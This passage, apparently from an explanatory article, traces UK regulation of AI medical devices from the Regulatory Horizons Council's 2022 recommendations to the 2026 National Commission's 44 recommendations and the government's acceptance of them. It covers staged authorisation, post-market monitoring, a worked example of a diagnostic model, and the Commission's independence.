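| 4. Generalisability and bias | Accepted | Existing law covers these risks; the MHRA will write guidance | Sharing the evidence with other safety bodies |
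| 6. Early access | Accepted | A pilot of the fast route, running since 2023; stronger monitoring law from June 2025 | Provisional registration |
| 7. Local checks | In principle | Guidance on testing at the hospital and introducing devices in stages | A duty to test locally |
| 8. Monitoring | Accepted | The new monitoring law; work with the NHS on a platform for deploying AI | A central store of approved bodies' data |
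| 9. Updates | In principle | Work with NHS partners on safe deployment; change control plans, mentioned under 7 | Updating models inside secure NHS systems |
| 10. Contracts | In principle | Guidance for makers on ending support for a product | A duty to agree a "Plan B" |
| 12. Public register | In principle | The existing public database of all registered devices, with risk class and maker | A duty to publish the intended use |

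The monitoring law was the firmest commitment, since it places new duties on makers. But it applies to medical devices in general, and the government had outlined its reform of device law in June 2022, before the Council reported. Most of the promised guidance belonged to an MHRA programme, begun in 2021, that the Council had praised and wanted the government to fund. The letter therefore shows that the government and the Council agreed on a great deal, but it is weak evidence that the Council changed the government's mind.

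Merron promised no long-term funding settlement for the MHRA. She pointed to £1 million from the NHS AI Lab for the AI Airlock pilot, and said the agency was expanding its capacity in AI "within existing resources". The Council had treated a lack of resources as a threat to the whole reform programme, so this was probably the most serious weakness in the reply.

The Council's preference for light legislation also made it easier for the government to agree without imposing new duties. Recommendations 4 and 10 both say that makers "should be required" to do something, while recommendation 3 asks for as little new law as possible. The government accepted recommendation 3 outright and answered much of the rest with guidance. The Council favoured guidance because regulators can revise it quickly, but it also warned that companies can dispute what guidance means and that the courts have the last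 word. The letter said that contracts were a matter for purchasing rules, not device law, but did not say who would write those rules.

The Council's recommendations also do not deal specifically with AI that generates text or images. This was a gap by 2025, but the Council could hardly have foreseen it, because it reported in the month that OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Merron asked her officials to discuss with the Council a formal review of generative AI in health care.

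### Evidence to Parliament

The House of Commons opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, and the Birmingham group submitted evidence the following month. The group made many of the same points as the Council and told MPs to expect the Council's report shortly, but did not mention that Denniston had led the work.

The submission also drew on algorithmic audits that members of the group had carried out in the NHS, which they found valuable but demanding of staff time and new skills. They compared hospitals with airlines, which pay for ground crew as well as pilots. They reported that most device makers faced certification delays of more than 12 months. They also pointed out that the public could not search UK safety notices by device or maker, whereas the United States and Australia had searchable databases of harm linked to medical devices.

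The group also covered software outside the Council's remit. Health apps that do not count as medical devices faced no health regulation, even though some claimed to detect heart problems or cancer. Hospital booking software could also do harm. A program designed to fill every appointment might learn to disadvantage the kinds of patient who miss appointments most often.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted the group's view of "black box" AI, whose reasoning nobody can follow, in its report *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The group argued that doctors already use treatments they do not fully understand, and that a device need not be explainable if there is good evidence that it works safely across the patients it is meant for. The report also included opposing views, such as that of the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who called it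 "a counsel of despair" to suppose that future AI must be unexplainable.

The committee's final position was close to the group's. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accepted that some models will remain unexplainable and recommended checking their outputs instead. The group may have helped to persuade the MPs, but the committee had received more than 100 submissions, and the argument applies to AI well beyond medicine.

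### The NICE evidence standards

Liu and Denniston were more directly involved in the 2022 update of NICE's evidence standards framework, as academic leads. NICE extended the framework to cover AI and added an early deployment option. The Regulatory Horizons Council described NICE and the MHRA's cooperation on the framework as a model for how the two should work together.

The Council's recommendation 6 asked NICE to recognise an early deployment route, yet the Council also cited the 2022 framework as already containing one, so on this point it was endorsing something its own lead author had helped to develop. NICE did put the route into a working framework. Liu and Denniston helped shape that framework as a whole, but their role does not show which of its standards came from their research.

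## The national commission on healthcare AI, 2025 to 2026

On 26 September 2025 the MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Denniston, to advise the agency on a new set of rules for healthcare AI products. According to the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, every stroke unit in England was already using AI to help read brain scans, and half of hospital trusts were introducing it to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer.

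Ministers wanted AI tools to reach patients sooner as well as to be safe. They had promised to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and hoped clearer rules would speed up access and attract investment. They also asked the Commission to look straight away at products, such as AI scribes, that were held back by uncertainty about the rules.

The Commission could only advise. But at the launch, before its first meeting, Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, promised that the agency "will act on the recommendations".

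### Members and working groups

The core group started with 12 members and had 14 by December 2025. Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair. Other members included the legal scholar Richard Susskind, the head of Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, and Jennifer Dixon, head of the health policy charity the Health Foundation. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI in the United States, said he would bring "the voice of the private sector".

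None of the 14 had a main post at a large technology company. Those companies took part through four working groups, whose members the MHRA listed by organisation in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026):

- Cross-Whitehall, chaired by Tallon, with 13 public bodies including NICE, NHS England and the AI Security Institute
- Devolved Authorities, chaired by Cathie Sudlow of the University of Edinburgh, for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland
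- Health Systems, chaired by Hughes, with 31 organisations including hospitals, medical royal colleges, the patient body National Voices and the University of Birmingham
- Technology, chaired by the Cambridge machine learning professor Neil Lawrence, with another 31 organisations, among them Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Palantir

Because the MHRA gave no names apart from the chairs, the list does not show who represented Microsoft AI, where Liu works.

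### What the Commission heard

The MHRA reports that the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Only about 1,000 of them contributed through the formal call for evidence, the public workshops and the professional roundtables, so most of the rest presumably answered polls and surveys. Polls and surveys are useful for finding out what people want, but a poll answer provides much less evidence than a day's discussion.

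The call for evidence ran from December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of those who answered disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. In addition, 61% considered the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient, and 65% wanted more done to monitor devices after sale.

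Respondents disagreed about how far reform should go. Most health professionals, healthcare providers and companies wanted "significant reform" but not a "complete overhaul". Patients and the public split almost evenly, with 34% for reform and 35% for an overhaul, according to the MHRA (2026). Respondents agreed even less on who should be liable when AI contributes to harm. Some named the professional who used it, others the hospital or the maker. At their second meeting, the commissioners had called unclear liability a significant obstacle to adoption, according to the MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

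These respondents chose to take part, and every question was optional, so the percentages describe only the people who answered, not the country as a whole. The MHRA also cautioned that the responses were views and experiences, not findings about how well the current system performs.

The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos went into more depth with 78 members of the public in workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. Accuracy was the participants' top priority, but they also wanted human oversight and rules in proportion to the risk, and they did not want AI to give any group worse care. The MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) mentions further roundtables with more than 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and other representatives.

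### Denniston's case for regulation

Early in the Commission's work, Denniston wrote a post for the MHRA's blog, *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, offering what he called "compass points rather than a map". He centred the future rules on the safety of patients and the public, but observed that nobody tries to live in "absolute safety" in ordinary life. On this view, a regulator can't remove risk altogether, so it has to decide how much is acceptable.

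When the Commission reported a year later, he said a new tool "needs to earn its place and earn our trust" by showing that it is safe, works, and benefits patients and staff "without leaving people behind". The two positions are reasonably compatible. If some risk is acceptable and a product has to earn trust, it makes sense to introduce it gradually and monitor the results.

### The main recommendations

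The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its central argument was that the existing rules suit unchanging products, which a regulator can judge once, before sale. AI products may change often and perform differently depending on the data, staff and working habits around them. Lawrence said that generative AI in particular can behave differently in different circumstances and evolve after its first use.

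The first recommendation concerns which software counts as a device and in what risk class. Many makers of AI devices classify their own products as class I, so outsiders know little about the risks and benefits. The Commission thought some of these products might need more than self-registration before use, while low-risk ones should still face light rules.

For new AI models it proposed staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates of learner drivers. A model would first go into use under close supervision and strict limits. If it proved safe and effective, it could get fuller authorisation. HTN adds that the first users could be hospitals that can demonstrate "AI readiness", meaning they have the computer systems, management and skills to use AI safely.

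Makers also need to update models to keep them working well, but the Commission found that current rules make this hard. It wanted the MHRA to let makers plan changes and get them authorised in advance. Makers would report more regularly on performance in actual use, and there would be a route for reporting that a model was getting worse. The MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report suspected problems with medicines and devices.

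Contracts would state which risk controls and regulatory commitments makers and healthcare providers were each responsible for, so that front-line staff were not left to manage everything after installation. The health departments would develop a toolbox for hospitals to assess their own readiness, and hospitals would share the methods that worked. The Department of Health and Social Care would also bring organisations together to ensure that patients who receive substandard care can get redress.

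The remaining ideas are about openness and enforcement. The public should be able to look up a device's safety record, including incidents, and patients should know when AI is used in their care. The MHRA should have stronger powers, including the power to fine manufacturers that break the law.

### One product in the proposed system

Suppose a company builds a language model that reads a patient's notes in an emergency department and lists the most likely diagnoses. Today the company might describe the program as an aid to thinking, put it in class I and start selling it. The MHRA has yet to work out many of the details, but under a reformed classification the program might have to pass an outside check before it is sold, because a doctor who trusts the list could overlook a heart attack.

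The company applies for staged authorisation. The MHRA allows three AI-ready hospitals to use the program, on condition that a doctor makes the diagnosis and that staff record each case in which the program leaves out the right answer. The contract requires the company to investigate these cases and the hospitals to train their staff. Patients are told that the department uses AI.

In the first six months the program leaves out the right diagnosis in 4% of serious cases. The company then wants to replace the program's language model with a newer one. Its change plan, which the MHRA has already approved, allows this if the new version does at least as well on a fixed set of test cases. The new version passes, but at one hospital the rate rises to 9% because doctors there write shorter notes than the ones in the test set. Monitoring reveals the problem, the company reports it, and the hospital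 goes back to the old version. A company that hid the figures could be fined.

At the end, the MHRA would decide whether to grant the program full authorisation. Anyone could then look up its safety record, including the bad months at the third hospital.

The hardest step is noticing that the share of serious cases missed has risen from 4% to 9%. Someone has to establish the right diagnosis for each patient, which may take weeks, and a single hospital may see too few serious cases to distinguish a real rise from chance. With 100 serious cases, the expected difference is only five more missed diagnoses. The system would therefore work better if hospitals pooled their results.

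### What is new since 2022

Much of this will be familiar from the Regulatory Horizons Council's report of 2022.

| Subject | The Council, 2022 | The Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | A fast route for products the NHS badly needs, and provisional registration | Staged authorisation, with use at hospitals that show they are ready |
| Model updates | Plans that set out in advance what a maker may change | Advance authorisation of planned changes |
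| Contracts | A joint response to problems, including a "Plan B" | Risk controls and regulatory commitments for both sides |
| Public information | A register of all AI devices, and searchable reports of harm | Searchable safety information on each device, including incidents |

The early access proposal has changed most. The Council mainly asked whether a product was promising enough, while the Commission also asks whether the hospital is fit to use it. The idea also has a better chance than it did before, when the government's 2025 reply to the Council did not address provisional registration.

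The Commission's advice on updates is its least new. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the government had already published draft pre-market rules covering predetermined change control plans before the Commission reported. These plans would probably have entered UK law without the Commission.

The Commission's proposals on contracts and public information cover subjects on which the government had agreed with the Council only "in principle". The Commission widened the contract idea from handling failures to dividing responsibility in general. The Council's 15 recommendations did not include fines, the readiness toolbox or reform of class I.

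Denniston led both inquiries, so the overlap is weak evidence that two groups reached the same conclusions independently. However, the Commission consulted far more people than the Council, and it asked the public directly, which the Council had hardly done. Most of what the Commission collected was opinion about the rules rather than measurements of how often AI devices harm patients.

### The government's reply and AI Airlock

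The Council had waited more than two years for a full reply. The Commission waited 26 days. On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, and James Frith, the health innovation minister, said it did so "in full". The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets three deadlines:

- draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026
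- a consultation on which products count as devices and how to classify them, starting in 2027
- a roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027

Denniston told Healthcare Today (*Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026) that he was "delighted" and that the government had listened to the public as well as to the Commission. The commitments vary in strength. The government has set a date for the guidance on changes, but on staged authorisation it has promised only to explore new pathways. Until the roadmap appears, "in full" means that ministers agree with the direction, and it is hard to tell how much they will pay for or put into law.

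The most immediate result is Phase 3 of AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for trying out rules on real products. Liu sits on AI Airlock's board. After a pilot and a second phase, the government has funded the scheme for three more years. Phase 3 covers monitoring and managing devices after they go into use. Applications opened on the day of the government's reply, and the MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November 2026.

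Denniston called the choice of subject "an early sign of that shift in practice". The choice is also sensible, because the Commission's advice depends heavily on monitoring and a trial can show whether a given method catches a failing device. But developers volunteer for the scheme, and those that do may be better at monitoring their products than the average company.

### Can the NHS do the monitoring?

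Dixon, who was on the Commission, welcomed the report but said "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI at the scale needed. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* record that the commissioners had discussed the same question in December 2025, along with the state of hospitals' computer systems and leadership.

The Commission proposes to share the work with makers through contracts, give hospitals a toolbox, and start with the hospitals that are ready. This is a fair plan for the first stage, when a few well-equipped hospitals supervise a few products. It is less convincing for the whole NHS, because a hospital that learns from the toolbox that it lacks a data analyst still has to find and pay one.

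*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial safeguard. A doctor may be responsible on paper for a decision that the software has in practice already made. The article supports the Commission's approach and proposes protecting the points at which people exercise judgement, for instance by limiting which actions AI may take. Participants in the public workshops made human oversight a condition of using AI, and a nominal check would not meet that condition.

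### Does early access weaken protection?

In March 2026 the commissioners discussed accrediting AI-ready healthcare providers to use new systems sooner, but they had reservations. Denniston stressed that the papers were meant to stimulate discussion and that nobody was actively developing the scheme. According to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026), members said the scheme should not reduce makers' responsibility to show that their systems are safe, perform well and improve patients' outcomes. They also wanted better monitoring to support early use on a large scale, and a fast way to settle disputes.

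Supporters can reply that patients already encounter AI products about which little is known, including some whose own makers assigned them to class I. For those products, supervised use with compulsory evidence-gathering would be an improvement. But where a maker would otherwise have to provide full evidence first, staged authorisation exposes some patients to more uncertainty. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the product could help them and how quickly the hospital can stop using it.

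AI scribes show how a technology can be used before there is enough evidence about its effects. The government wanted the Commission to help speed up their adoption. A year later, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, had opened an investigation into their use in hospitals. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, welcomed the Commission's report in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), but described scribes as a technology whose effects on patient safety were "not fully understood".

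### The Commission's independence

The MHRA created the Commission, provided its secretariat and was the main recipient of its advice, though it describes the Commission as independent. Tallon chaired one of the working groups, and Paul Goldsmith, a non-executive director of the MHRA, was a commissioner. Sudlow, another member, called the body "this MHRA-led Commission" at the launch.

The MHRA helps to fund CERSI-AI, which Denniston directs, and its sister centre RADIANT, whose director, Gabriella Spinelli, was also a commissioner. Dixon's Health Foundation was the Commission's research partner. All four of CERSI-AI's founding industry partners had seats in the Technology group. One of them is the monitoring company Newton's Tree. Its chief executive, Haris Shuaib, called the emphasis on continuous monitoring "exactly right", saying that the company had seen performance change once systems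 were in routine use.

The published minutes of the meetings in October 2025, December 2025 and March 2026 give the members' main posts but record no declarations of interest. The minutes are short summaries, so members may have made declarations elsewhere.

After the call for evidence, the trade body techUK said that industry's priorities were "well represented in the evidence". But some of the final recommendations presumably go against what many companies want, especially fines and closer scrutiny of products that manufacturers can currently self-certify.
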